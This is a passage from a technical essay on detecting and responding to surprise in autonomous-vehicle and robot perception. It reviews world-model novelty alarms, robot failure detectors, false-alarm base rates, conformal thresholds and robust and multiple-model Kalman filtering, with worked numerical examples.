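The scene layer is closer to the proposal because it predicts which objects belong together. One neural network labels each object from its appearance, and another predicts the label from the types, sizes and positions of the objects around it. To check an object, the monitor holds all the other labels fixed, calculates how probable that object's label is, and counts an improbable label as a surprise.

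To test this, the team made 106,060 images of objects in strange settings. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen strange case gets a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The two networks together scored 0.98, and the appearance network alone scored 0.589. Roy and colleagues also tried the classifier's own confidence, expecting it to be lower for misplaced objects, and it scored 0.043. Reversing the ranking would raise that score to 0.957, so confidence also separates strange cases from ordinary ones well. The comparison with the appearance network is therefore more informative than the one with confidence, which overstates what context adds.

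Adding context made the system better at labelling ordinary objects but worse at labelling misplaced ones. With appearance alone, it labelled 77% of ordinary objects and 69% of misplaced ones correctly. With context added, those figures were 98% and 30%. The same expectation that makes an object surprising also biases its label towards something more usual. A car that perceives this way needs a surprise detector, because its labels are least reliable in the scenes that trigger the detector.

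The experiment used still images, so it did not test the proposal's central loop of prediction and correction. The scene layer also checks only detected objects, so it would not help with the red cars.

### Changing the rules of a game

Later experiments used learned world models, which do predict over time. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, added an alarm to DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. It looks for lasting changes in the world and needs no hand-set threshold. At each step, the alarm checks whether

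D(p ‖ p_memory) ≤ D(p ‖ p_nothing) − D(p ‖ p_image)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *p* is the distribution of the latent state given both the model's memory and the current image. The other distributions use only the memory, only the image, or neither. The left side is the Bayesian surprise of the image. The right side measures how much the image alone improves on a guess that uses neither the memory nor the image.

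Suppose the surprise is normally 1 nat and the right side is 9 − 3 = 6 nats. If the world changes, the memory predicts badly and the encoder extracts less information from the image. The surprise might rise to 8 nats while the right side falls to 9 − 5 = 4, and the alarm goes off because the surprise is now larger. It is useful to avoid a hand-set threshold because engineers would need some idea of the coming changes to tune it.

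The tests covered Atari games, a small grid world and simulated robots seen through a camera. After training, the experimenters changed something in each environment and ran 300 episodes. They designed the method before choosing the Atari and robot tests, so they are less likely to have fitted it to those tests. For comparison, they tuned two other detectors for each environment. One compares predicted and corrected images pixel by pixel, and the other, RIQN, combines five predictive networks with cumulative sums.

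In unchanged environments, the new alarm had a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, while RIQN averaged 31% in the games and 28% on the robots. When the cars in the road-crossing game Freeway became invisible, the alarm went off at once, with an AUC of at least 0.99. This differs from the red-car case because the model had learned to predict cars on the road. The alarm took an average of 53 steps to detect that a boxer had lost the use of an arm. When the friction under a walking figure changed, the delays were 6 and 17 steps.

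The alarm failed when the joints of a four-legged robot became looser or stiffer. The AUC was 0.51 in both cases, and the detection delays were 90 and 113 steps. If the false-alarm rate is close to 1% per step, the alarm would go off by chance about once every 100 steps. RIQN did no better on this robot. It was much faster on a pole-balancing task, but its false-alarm rate there reached 68%.

A surprise detector can also raise a false alarm when the system has seen too little of its world. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this in a grid world with a door. During training, the agent always started on the left and never needed to look at the back of the door. When it later saw the back, the detector flagged this as a change in the world. Only 49% of the detector's classifications in that test were correct. After they trained the agent from both sides, the figure rose to 91%.

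A simpler approach is to predict several steps ahead, wait, and compare the predictions with what happened. Domberg and Schildbach (2025) did this with DreamerV3 in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*. Their program averages the absolute error over 16 predicted steps, so the full error for any moment is available only 16 steps later. In one test, they hit a flying 600 g quadcopter with a broomstick, and the error peaked clearly before returning to its earlier level.

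Another test shows why a single threshold can fail. After a simulated robot arm had picked up a ball and was holding it in place, the experimenters tripled the gear ratio of its elbow. The error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. But it had already reached about 1.5 during the normal pickup, so any threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have raised an alarm during ordinary work. The error in the elbow's speed alone showed the fault more clearly. Domberg and Schildbach could not distinguish some changes from noise in the average error, and they reported no detection or false-alarm rates. The errors did help them find mistakes in their set-up, such as flipped coordinate axes.

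### Dropped cables and needles

Tests on physical robots have so far involved few failures. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre while a technician steers it remotely. They trained a small world model on 83 successful runs. The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next latent state, and the average standard deviation serves as the alarm score. This score measures the model's uncertainty about what will happen, not surprise in the strict sense. They also tested the prediction error, which does measure surprise.

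The uncertainty score caught 95.1% of failures, which were mostly dropped cables, and gave false alarms on 12.1% of successful runs. The prediction error caught 87.5%, with 11.7% false alarms. Ward and colleagues suggest that uncertainty did better because a prediction can be close to the result by luck, even in an unfamiliar situation. The best rival method caught 91.3% with a much larger network. But the test set had only nine failures, and the percentages are averages over 32 ways of dividing the same successful runs between calibration and testing. Each failure accounts for 11 percentage points, so the 3.8-point lead over the best rival is about a third of a failure. Even a detector that caught all nine could miss up to 28% of such failures, at 95% confidence.

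A larger test gave the opposite result for uncertainty. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran four surgical training tasks, two on a real robot and two in simulation. The test set had 80 successful runs and 320 failed ones, with faults such as dropped needles and blood on the lens. Their world model learns to turn random Gaussian noise into a plausible next latent state, given the recent images and the robot's commands. To score what happened, they run this process backwards. A normal result should map back to noise near the centre of the bell curve, and the noise's squared distance from the centre is the surprise score. Like d², this score allows for more than one normal outcome better than a plain error does.

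The table compares scores from the same kind of world model, with false-alarm rates in brackets.

| Score | Failures caught, wrist camera | Failures caught, fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after running backwards | 95.6% (2.5%) | 46.2% (0%) |
| The same, without the robot's commands | 83.4% (3.8%) | 46.9% (2.5%) |
| Prediction error | 19.7% (7.5%) | 23.4% (1.2%) |
| Spread of predictions | 4.1% (0%) | 1.6% (1.2%) |

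The last row shows an adapted version of the uncertainty score that Ward and colleagues used. This version measures the spread of 16 sampled predictions, whereas their model outputs standard deviations directly, so the poor result doesn't refute the earlier one. But it shows that a 95% detection rate on one robot is weak evidence that a related score will work on another. Moving the camera away from the instrument halved the best detection rate, so camera position matters as much as the choice of score.

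With the wrist camera, the detector also caught more of the failures that the experimenters introduced (98.7% of 230) than of those that arose naturally (87.8% of 90). When Huang and colleagues trained the model four times from different random starts, it averaged 93.4% detection and 4.7% false alarms.

### When most alarms are false

A detection rate is the share of failures that set off the alarm. An operator who hears an alarm needs a different number, the share of alarms that come from failures:

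share of alarms that are real = D·b / (D·b + F·(1 − b))

*D* is the detection rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate and *b* is the share of runs that fail. In the surgical test, 320 of the 400 runs failed, so *b* was 80%. With the wrist camera, 306 failed runs and two successful runs set off the alarm, so more than 99% of alarms were correct.

Now suppose a working robot fails once in a thousand runs. In 100,000 runs there are 100 failures, and the detector catches about 96 of them. It also gives a false alarm in 2.5% of the 99,900 successful runs, or about 2,500 times. Only about one alarm in 27 is real, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed. Staff who stop the robot for 26 false alarms are likely to take the next alarm less seriously.

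For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. By the 3/n rule in the last section, engineers would need about 3,000 successful runs without a false alarm to show this. The surgical test had 80 successful runs, and two of them set off the alarm. The 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate is therefore 0.7% to 8.7%. The AUC does not help here, because it does not depend on how common failures are.

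The absence of an alarm is more informative. In the same example, a run without an alarm has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being a failure, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the detector's result is known. This figure applies only if future failures resemble those in the test.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Most of the robot detectors of 2026 set their alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which derives an error bound from past errors. Huang and colleagues recorded 19 successful runs for each task and set the threshold at the highest score in any of them. A new successful run causes a false alarm if its score exceeds that threshold. If all 20 runs are equally likely to have the highest score, the false-alarm rate is 1 in 20, or 5%.

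In general, for *n* successful runs and an accepted false-alarm rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest peak, where *k* is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Unlike the chi-squared test, this method doesn't assume that errors are Gaussian. It also needs no examples of failure.

The one condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally likely. Successive frames of one run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the last. Ward and colleagues reduce each run to a single number, so only whole runs have to be exchangeable.

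Even when the condition holds, a small calibration set limits the guarantee. With n calibration runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed is 1/(n + 1). This is 12.5% for the seven runs in the cable study, and guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 runs. The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets engineers might have collected. With 19 runs, there is a 13.5% chance that the resulting threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

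In the cable study, Ward and colleagues aimed for false alarms on 15% of successful runs, but five of the eight scores they compared gave false alarms on 19% to 45%. They attribute this to the small number of runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction for small samples and so describes its false-alarm level as approximate. Developers also choose very different false-alarm targets. *Foresight* (2026) uses 2% on two simulated benchmarks, 10% on a real robot and 20% on a third simulation, so detection rates from different tests are hard to compare.

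Some detectors let the threshold change during a run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes setting it at each time step to the average score of successful runs plus a margin. This could allow for the harmless peak in the score when the simulated arm picks up its ball. When Huang and colleagues tried a threshold of this kind, false alarms with the wrist camera fell from 2.5% to zero, but detection fell from 95.6% to 87.5%. The approach suits a robot that repeats a task with similar timing better than it suits a car in traffic.

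A conformal threshold limits false alarms but does not guarantee that a detector will catch failures. A detector that gave each run a random score would satisfy the false-alarm guarantee at 5% and catch 5% of failures. A real detector's score may not rise for some faults. For instance, a frozen camera keeps sending familiar images. In the surgical test, a detector that scored single images caught at most one of ten frozen cameras. The world model caught nine with the wrist camera and ten with the fixed one, because it also used the robot's movement commands, which implied that the picture should change. Without the commands, it caught two with either camera.

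The guarantee on false alarms also no longer holds when conditions differ from those in the calibration runs, and these are the conditions the detector is meant to catch. If engineers calibrate a detector in one operating theatre and then move the robot to another with brighter lamps, every normal run may score above the old threshold and set off the alarm. Or the lamps may wash out the image and lower every score, so that the detector misses failures. Engineers can't tell from the calibration data which will happen.

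Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their use of the method violates exchangeability because of wear, sensor drift and changes in the surroundings. They suggest recalibrating during long deployments, but this requires new runs that someone has judged to be normal. If a sensor has been drifting unnoticed, those runs contain its error, and the new threshold allows for it.

### Warning time and harm avoided

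A safety monitor has to do more than detect that something is unusual. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that most research concentrates on detection, and much less deals with which threats matter, what the monitor should require, or how the system should recover. They also criticise the usual test of whether a monitor recognises data unlike the training data. Because unfamiliar data can be harmless and familiar data can still produce wrong answers, they prefer to count how many wrong answers a monitor catches.

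Even a wrong answer is not in itself dangerous. For a simple robot, engineers can turn "do not hit a person" into a check that compares the braking distance with the nearest laser reading. Ferreira and colleagues point out that such a check is much harder to write when machine learning has to find the person.

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), another review, concludes that no single monitor covers every risk. Its table lists 16 monitors, including the one by Roy and colleagues. Half were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The table records what each monitor observes and what kind of event it captures, but not how early the alarm comes or whether it prevented an accident. Only one of the 16, which monitors a 3D object detector, targets missed objects.

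Whether an alarm can prevent an accident depends on warning time, the time between the alarm and the last moment when a response can still prevent harm. The experiments instead measure the delay from the start of the fault to the alarm, which is easier to define. In the surgical test, the delay averaged 0.98 seconds, ranging from 0.07 seconds for blood on the lens to 3.4 seconds for an unfamiliar starting position. These averages exclude failures that the detector missed. The alarm for a dropped needle came on average 0.44 seconds after the drop, in time to stop the next movement but too late to save the needle. A car moving at 50 km/h would travel nearly 14 m during a 0.98-second delay in braking, which would roughly double its stopping distance on a dry road.

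A fast average detection time can also be misleading. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can achieve one by raising an alarm immediately on every run. It therefore ranks only detectors that correctly classify at least 40% of failures and 40% of successes. A detector that stops six in ten successful runs can still meet this threshold. Ward and colleagues show one failure in which uncertainty rose before the robot dropped the cable. However, uncertainty also tends to rise when the robot abandons an attempt to grasp a cable, which is not a failure.

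To measure how much harm a detector prevents, experimenters would have to run the same situations with and without it, let its alarms change what the robot does, and compare the number of accidents. None of the alarm studies above did this. Zollicoffer and colleagues treat the response to an alarm as out of scope, Huang and colleagues leave recovery to future work, and Domberg and Schildbach suggest an emergency stop but don't test one.

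The closest comparison is *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025), which used a novelty score to help a simulated robot choose its plan, not to raise an alarm. Jing and Boularias trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the latent states in the training data. Because this network reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, they used its reconstruction error to penalize plans whose predicted states looked unfamiliar. The robot had to move grains, rope or cloth into a target shape. Compared with the same planner without the penalty, the remaining distance from the target fell by 7% for grains, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth.

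These figures come from five scenes per task, and each uses the penalty weight that worked best for that task. With half the best weight, the robot did worse on grains than with no penalty. The method also computes the score from predicted states, before any observation can contradict them. If a predicted sequence drifts back towards familiar states, as Berger and colleagues observed in another world model, its penalty may stay low even when the prediction is wrong. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their method steers the robot away from anything it has not seen, which is of little use to a car already in an unfamiliar situation.

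## After a surprise, what should be revised?

What a system should revise after a surprise depends on the cause, and one large prediction error is rarely enough to identify it. Suppose the car predicts a gap of 40 m and receives a reading of 50 m. If the sensor glitched, the car should keep its estimate. If the car ahead has left the lane and the next one is 50 m away, it should move its estimate to about 50 m. A third possibility is that its model of how the world changes is wrong, for instance because the car ahead is braking while the motion model still has the gap closing at 10 metres per second. That fault seldom produces a 10 m error in a tenth of a second. It produces smaller errors that recur after every correction until the system changes the motion model.

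Statisticians call a bad reading an additive outlier and a sudden change in the state an innovative outlier. Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020), in *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter*, point out that the two have similar effects on the next observation but quite different effects on later ones. A bad reading doesn't affect the readings after it, whereas a sudden change in the state carries over. With other changes, such as a slight shift in a quantity's trend, many observations may pass before any looks abnormal.

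### Filters that commit to one explanation

Many filters avoid the question by assuming an answer. An outlier-rejecting filter discards any reading with too large a d², so after the 50 m reading it stays at 40 m. Ruckdeschel (2010), in *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work*, describes a milder version that uses every reading but limits how far it can move the estimate. If *K v* is the ordinary correction and *b* is the limit, the filter applies

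K v · min(1, b / |K v|)

With a limit of 1 m, the 50 m reading moves the estimate to 41 m instead of 42.5 m. Ruckdeschel treats the loss of accuracy in normal conditions as an insurance premium. In this example that loss is small, about a 0.4% increase in the expected squared error of one update, because the limit affects only errors above 4 m.

The other family assumes that the world has changed. One method raises the variance of the prediction until the error is within the expected range. With a predicted variance of 97 and a sensor variance of 3, the expected variance of the error is 100, so a 10 m error is one standard deviation. The gain rises to 0.97 and the estimate moves to 49.7 m. Ruckdeschel's version limits how much of the error the filter can attribute to sensor noise. The ordinary filter attributes 7.5 m to noise, and a limit of 3 m would move the estimate to 47 m. He also calls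 this the "hysteric filter", because it follows any change in the readings.

| Filter | Estimate after the 50 m reading | Error if the gap is 40 m | Error if the gap is 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the reading | 40 m | 0 m | 10 m |
| Limits the correction to 1 m | 41 m | 1 m | 9 m |
| Ordinary Kalman filter | 42.5 m | 2.5 m | 7.5 m |
| Limits the noise to 3 m | 47 m | 7 m | 3 m |
| Raises the predicted variance to 97 | 49.7 m | 9.7 m | 0.3 m |

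The two errors in each row add up to 10 m, so a filter that gives a single number can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Simulations in *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers* (2012) show the same pattern. All the filters gave almost the same results on clean data. The filter built for changes followed a real jump almost immediately, while the ordinary one lagged. The filter built for outliers ignored spikes that distorted the ordinary filter's estimates.

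Protecting a filter against the wrong kind of outlier does harm. Fisch and colleagues note that a filter made robust to bad readings responds to a real change even less than an ordinary Kalman filter. If the gap really has jumped by 10 m, the ordinary filter takes eight readings to bring its error down to about 1 m, and the filter with the 1 m limit takes eleven. This delay matters most when the jump is towards the car.

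An adaptive filter adjusts its assumed noise levels while running. The Sage–Husa filter, which Shinohara and colleagues use as a comparison, raises *Q*, the variance of unpredicted motion, after a large error. At its fastest setting, the 50 m reading would raise *Q* from 0.25 to 6.25. The filter still moves only to 42.5 m on that reading, but its gain for the next one is 0.7 instead of 0.25. It therefore reacts one reading late, and a second glitch after the first would throw its estimate off more.

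Ruckdeschel's hybrid combines the two families by waiting to see whether large errors persist. It runs both filters in parallel and normally reports the estimate of the one that limits corrections. After five large errors in a row, it replaces the last five estimates with those of the filter that follows changes, and continues from there. In this example, five readings take half a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 m. Because the hybrid requires five large errors in a row, the test for each one can be quite sensitive. If one reading in ten exceeds the threshold by chance, and the errors are independent, five in a row will occur about once every three hours. Ruckdeschel presents the hybrid as a heuristic with less theory behind it than the separate filters, and it performs poorly when a glitch and a real change fall within the same five readings.

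### Keeping several explanations open

The alternative is to keep both explanations and give each a probability. Suppose that at any reading the chance of a glitch is 0.02 and the chance of a change is 0.01, and that after either one, any reading from 0 to 100 m is equally likely. The three explanations then score as follows, where each score is the prior chance multiplied by the probability density of a 50 m reading:

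- Glitch: 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002
- Change: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- Ordinary noise: 0.97 × 0.00000074 = 0.0000007

The reading practically rules out noise, so something unusual has happened. It doesn't help distinguish between the other two explanations, because both predict it equally well. The odds between them are still 2 to 1 in favor of a glitch.

The average of the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, is about 43.3 m, which is almost certainly wrong. Fisch and colleagues make this objection to several earlier filters that allow for both kinds of outlier but summarise the result as a distribution with one peak. After an abnormal reading, the distribution should usually have two peaks, here near 40 m and 50 m. Their own filter uses particles, each with a guess about which part of the noise was abnormal and by how much. Given that guess, an ordinary Kalman filter calculates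 the rest exactly. The filter draws its guesses using the new reading, since guesses made without it would almost never include a rare and extreme event. For a change in trend that shows only later, it draws new guesses about past moments using the observations since.

To keep the filter's output easy to interpret, Fisch and colleagues assume that at most one anomaly occurs at any moment. This matters for safety because, if two sensors glitch together, the filter has no particle for that event, and a change in the state may be the best remaining explanation.

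Engineers who track aircraft and satellites have long used a simpler method, the interacting multiple-model filter. Like the filters that weigh a bicycle against a pedestrian, it runs one Kalman filter for each way the world might be behaving, which engineers call a mode, and weights each mode by how well its filter predicted the readings. *Fault Detection and Identification* (2016), which applies the method to a model of a robot, describes two further steps in each cycle:

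- Mixing: each filter starts from a blend of all the filters' last estimates, weighted by how likely each earlier mode was to lead into its own.
- Combination: the system averages the estimates by the modes' weights when it needs a single answer.

Mixing keeps the number of filters manageable. Without it, two modes would produce 1,024 possible histories after ten readings, each with its own filter.

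This method can also catch a wrong model of motion if the right one is in the set. *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection* (2026) uses one model for a satellite that is coasting and one for when it is firing its thrusters. It gives them starting probabilities of 90% and 10%, and declares a manoeuvre when the second becomes dominant. The same probabilities can be applied to the braking example, where one filter has the gap closing at 10 metres per second and the other, correctly, at 15. Their predictions differ by only half a metre at first. Without mixing, turning odds of 9 to 1 against the correct model into 9 to 1 in its favour would take 14 readings on average, or 1.4 seconds. A wrong motion model is therefore harder to identify than a jump of several metres, which one further reading can usually confirm.

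The designer also has to set the chance of switching from one mode to another. According to *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015), adjusting it only trades peak error during a manoeuvre against error in steady motion. The filter is attractive because its weights do the job of a separate manoeuvre detector.

The modes can be faults instead of motions. *Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Identification Using Multiple Model-based Hybrid Kalman Filter* (2015) monitors a gas turbine with one model for healthy sensors and five others, each for a fault in a different sensor, such as a bias of 3%. The model that matches the actual fault has the smallest prediction errors, so its probability rises. These six models cover one faulty sensor at a time, but covering every pair of faulty sensors as well would take sixteen.

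When possible explanations for a surprise predict almost the same readings, a system may be able to take an action that makes their predictions differ. *Optimal Active Fault Detection in Inverter-Based Grids* (2022) describes adding a small, bounded test signal to an electrical grid to help distinguish faulty from normal operation. If the traffic behind allows it, a car could brake lightly and check whether the measured gap to the vehicle ahead changes as expected.

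### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a second distance sensor, also with a variance of 3, reads 49 m at the same moment. If the gap has changed, the first reading implies that it is now near 50 m, so the second sensor should read close to that. If the first sensor glitched, the gap is still near 40 m, and a working sensor would almost never read 49 m. The second reading is about 18,700 times as probable if the gap changed as it is if the first sensor glitched, so the odds shift from 2 to 1 in favor of a glitch to about 9,400 to 1 in favor of a change.

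This calculation assumes that the second sensor never glitches. If it also glitches 2% of the time, independently of the first, two separate glitches become the most likely way to get readings of 50 m and 49 m from an unchanged gap. The odds in favor of a change then fall to about 350 to 1. The second sensor's precision now barely affects these odds, because its glitch rate limits how high they can go.

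The odds fall much further if the sensors share a fault. A wet road sign, for instance, might reflect both a radar beam and a laser beam and give both sensors the same false distance. Let *c* be the share of the first sensor's glitches that affect the second sensor in the same way. The odds for a change then cannot exceed

1 / (2c)

The full calculation gives about 43 to 1 if one glitch in a hundred is shared, and about 5 to 1 if one in ten is. Better sensors would not raise that figure, and neither would more readings from the same pair while the fault lasts. To claim 350 to 1, engineers would have to show that the sensors share well under one glitch in seven hundred, which they can't do by testing each sensor on its own.

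Further readings from the first sensor can help distinguish a glitch from a real change, as a second sensor can. If glitches never lasted more than one frame, one more reading would be enough. If a glitch has an even chance of continuing from each frame to the next, each further reading near the new value only doubles the odds of a real change. Ten more readings would then raise the odds to about 500 to 1, but would take one second.

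### Adjusting the sensors, the model or the world

Jha and colleagues hold that a system can respond to surprise in only three ways: by adjusting its sensors, its model or the world. It can also combine them. Adjusting the sensors may mean ignoring one for a while, changing the software that interprets it or finding a substitute. For example, if a car's cameras lose the lane markings in fog, it can infer the lanes from the movements of neighbouring cars, which radar still detects. Adjusting the model ranges from widening its uncertainty to discarding it and building a new one from a few frames of bottom-up perception. The car adjusts the world by changing its own place in it, for example by moving into the shade of a nearby lorry when the sun dazzles its cameras.

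To choose between these, Jha and colleagues look at how many sensors are surprised and for how long.

| Pattern of surprise | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor or a few similar ones, briefly | A reflection or a misread image | Ignore them and rely on other sensors or on continuity |
| A whole class of sensor, or errors that last | Broken hardware, fog or glare | Find another way of sensing, or move the car |
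| Many sensors of different kinds | The world did not develop as predicted | Revise the model, or rebuild it |

These rules approximate the calculation above. Counting sensors works to the extent that they fail independently, which Jha and colleagues assume for different classes of sensor. How well ignoring a sensor works depends on how smoothly the world changes. A car that loses its view of the vehicle ahead for half a second can extrapolate from the last known speed. If that vehicle brakes at 7 metres per second squared during that time, the extrapolated gap will be less than a metre too long. After two seconds it will be 14 m too long. Jha and colleagues set the limit at "a few frames", and it ought to be short because the error grows this quickly.

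How long errors last is the weaker of the two guides to what should be revised. Jha and colleagues say in their description of the architecture that lasting errors may indicate broken hardware or fog. But in their outline of the assurance argument, they treat errors that last more than a few frames as a genuine surprise, which calls for repairing the model or acting in the world. A stuck sensor and a real obstacle both produce lasting errors, so duration alone cannot distinguish them. Someone has to specify how long each kind of fault tends to last, which Jha and colleagues do not do in their 2020 proposal.

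In their 2022 talk, Jha and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty. They add a second level of reasoning because the system needs a way to decide what information to trust when several sensors give surprising readings.

### The bicycle on the van

Level 1 is the fast loop that predicts and corrects. Level 2 is slower, can draw on general knowledge, and steps in when the prediction errors are large. Jha and colleagues give the example of a car on a freeway following a van with a bicycle painted on its back. From a distance, the detector labels the object a van. As the car gets closer and the painting becomes clear, the detector changes the label to bicycle or reports some confidence in each. Level 1 had predicted a van, so this is a surprise. Level 2 uses the fact that bicycles are legally barred from freeways to infer that the object must still be a van.

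Rules about counting sensors cannot resolve this case. Waiting would not help, because the painted bicycle gets clearer with every frame, and a second camera would detect it too. Resolving the conflict requires a fact that no sensor provides. Jha and colleagues sum up the benefit of such knowledge by saying that the more a system knows, the less it needs to sense.

The object's own history is stronger evidence than the law, though. The law only determines what is allowed on the freeway, and Jha and colleagues mention that some freeways do allow bicycles, although they set such exceptions aside. An object that is two metres wide and has been travelling at 90 km/h for the last ten seconds is not a bicycle on any road. The world model already holds both facts, provided it doesn't discard an object's history when the object's label changes.

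The painted bicycle also conflicts with another claim in the proposal. Jha and colleagues argue that Level 2 activities can only make the car safer, because they all make the model more conservative, leaving the car fewer actions to choose from. This is true of what they call ghosts, which are objects that the system adds to the model with a low probability because something might be there, such as a car hidden behind a lorry. If the reasoning is mistaken, the car has been more careful than it needed to be. But with the painted bicycle, Level 2 removes a possibility. If a cyclist really is riding close behind the van, the same inference deletes her from the model, and a plan that hits her then looks safe. A cautious version of Level 2 would keep the van and add the cyclist as a ghost until the car had better evidence, such as a distance measurement showing that the bicycle is flat against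 the van's doors.

### A pedestrian seen by one sensor

A harder test for the rules is a pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The camera detects her and the radar does not. Only the camera gives an unexpected reading, so under the rule in the first row of the table, the system should ignore the camera for a while.

The rule probably identifies the cause correctly. Suppose the chance of someone stepping out at this place and moment is 1 in 10,000. The camera's detector reports a pedestrian 80% of the time when one is there and 0.1% of the time when nobody is. The radar misses half of all pedestrians and gives a false return 1% of the time. The camera's report multiplies the odds by 800, and the lack of a radar return roughly halves them. The probability that the pedestrian is real is therefore about 4%, which makes a false detection about 24 times as likely.

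Acting on the more probable explanation would still be a mistake. Braking for nothing inconveniences the car's passengers and perhaps the driver behind, but ignoring a real pedestrian may kill her, so a 4% chance that she is there is ample reason to slow down. Finding the most likely cause of a surprise is therefore a different task from deciding what the model should contain. The condition that a model be safely approximate applies to the second task, and requires the pedestrian to stay in the model as long as she might be there.

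Waiting to see whether the detection persists is also risky. The car needs about 14 m to stop on a dry road. If it waits for five frames, or half a second, it travels 7 m before braking and reaches her at about 11 km/h. The wait may not show whether the detection is correct, because a false detection caused by a poster of a person at a bus stop will last as long as a true one would.

A better rule may be to treat doubtful detections like the ghosts of Level 2. Jha and colleagues introduce ghosts for objects that are out of sight, but a doubtful detection could enter the model in the same way, with a probability of 4% that rises or falls with each frame. The planner could then respond in proportion to that probability. This is less simple than the original rules because the system needs figures for how often each sensor misses a pedestrian or falsely detects one, and those rates vary with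 the weather, the distance and the pedestrian's clothing.

### Dropping the inputs that surprise

Ignoring a surprising sensor has been fully tested in experiments with learned world models. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer and colleagues give DreamerV3 several inputs and let it choose among them at every step. The program encodes each input on its own and measures the Bayesian surprise. It then removes the inputs one by one, starting with the most surprising, and measures the surprise of those that remain. It keeps the latent state with the lowest surprise. For seven inputs, this takes at most 14 evaluations, compared with 127 for trying every combination. During training, the program hides inputs at random so that a missing input doesn't itself cause surprise.

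Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this in two simulators. In CARLA, which simulates driving, the tasks were to stop at a sign, turn right and drive on a four-lane road while noise, glare, flickering brightness or delay affected up to five inputs. As more inputs failed, the unmodified program's scores often fell to near or below zero. The version that dropped inputs lost much less. It roughly matched a program trained with the same kind of noise, and did almost as well as a search through every combination of inputs. Delay lowered all the methods' scores somewhat, and stronger noise and flicker still caused sharp drops on the four-lane road. In Safety Gymnasium, which penalises collisions, the method also achieved a competitive ratio of score to safety cost when camera views failed.

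In each of these experiments, at least one input was unaffected. The method needs this because it picks the inputs that agree best with the prediction and cannot detect when all of them are wrong. This condition was also easier to meet in the simulator than it would be on a road. Four of the seven inputs available in CARLA are bird's-eye views drawn by the simulator, showing things such as the surrounding vehicles, the traffic signals or the route. A real car has no sensor that looks down on the traffic from above, so the unaffected input may have been one that a real car would not have.

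A second version handles a single input. The program rejects any image whose reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal, then runs on its own predictions until an acceptable image arrives. On the four-lane road, this version scored highest under all five kinds of corruption, and the share of corrupted frames mattered more than how badly each was corrupted. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted state gradually drifts from the real one, and suggest using the time for something cautious, such as pulling over.

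This version blanks the model's memory before reconstructing the image, so it tests whether the image looks like the training data, whatever the model had predicted. It therefore does not measure surprise in the strict sense. Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried Bayesian surprise for this job, alongside a classifier they had trained to recognise one kind of noise. With three-quarters of the frames corrupted by that noise, the classifier did much better, with an average score of 572 against 242 for Bayesian surprise. On glare, however, the classifier scored −578 and Bayesian surprise scored 100. Bayesian surprise was the more general signal, but the standard deviation of its scores was often larger than the average.

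They also applied the idea to Cosmos Predict 2.5, a large video generation model from Nvidia. On a clip of a robot arm pouring a drink, with 75% of the input corrupted, rejecting bad frames raised a quality score from 0.755 to 0.810, or about 7%. The gain was about 12% for glare and flicker and 3% for blocked areas of the image. The score measures qualities such as sharpness and smooth motion, so the gain shows that rejection keeps corruption out of the prediction, but not whether a robot using that prediction would act more safely.

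A system may discard accurate observations of a real change. If a pedestrian steps out and only the camera detects her, the camera is the input that disagrees with the prediction, so the selection rule drops it. In the distance example, if one sensor reads 40 m and the other 50 m, the rule keeps the 40 m reading every time. That would be right only if the world never changed in ways the model had not predicted. On their project page, Zollicoffer and colleagues limit the question to recognising unreliable observations when transitions become noisy.

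In a small side experiment that comes closer to the problem, Zollicoffer and colleagues altered the survival game Crafter. They made some enemies invisible on the agent's danger map, turned some harmless cows into attackers, or changed the colour of the grass. Only the colour change was a pure distraction. The agent's scores improved when it dropped surprising inputs, and when a change affected many inputs, it tended to do best by relying on the single least surprising one. The researchers interpret this as a return to predictable behaviour, but it does not show that the agent recognised the danger. One of the agent's six inputs records its health and may give the first sign that a cow is attacking, but the selection rule could drop that input because it is surprising.

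### Deferring the verdict

Shinohara and colleagues take the ambiguity of a single error as their starting point. A filter can respond to a surprise by relaxing its belief, which suits a changed world, or by relaxing its trust in the sensor, which suits a bad reading. Their method prepares to do both by the same proportion and leaves the choice to the next reading. It works in three steps:

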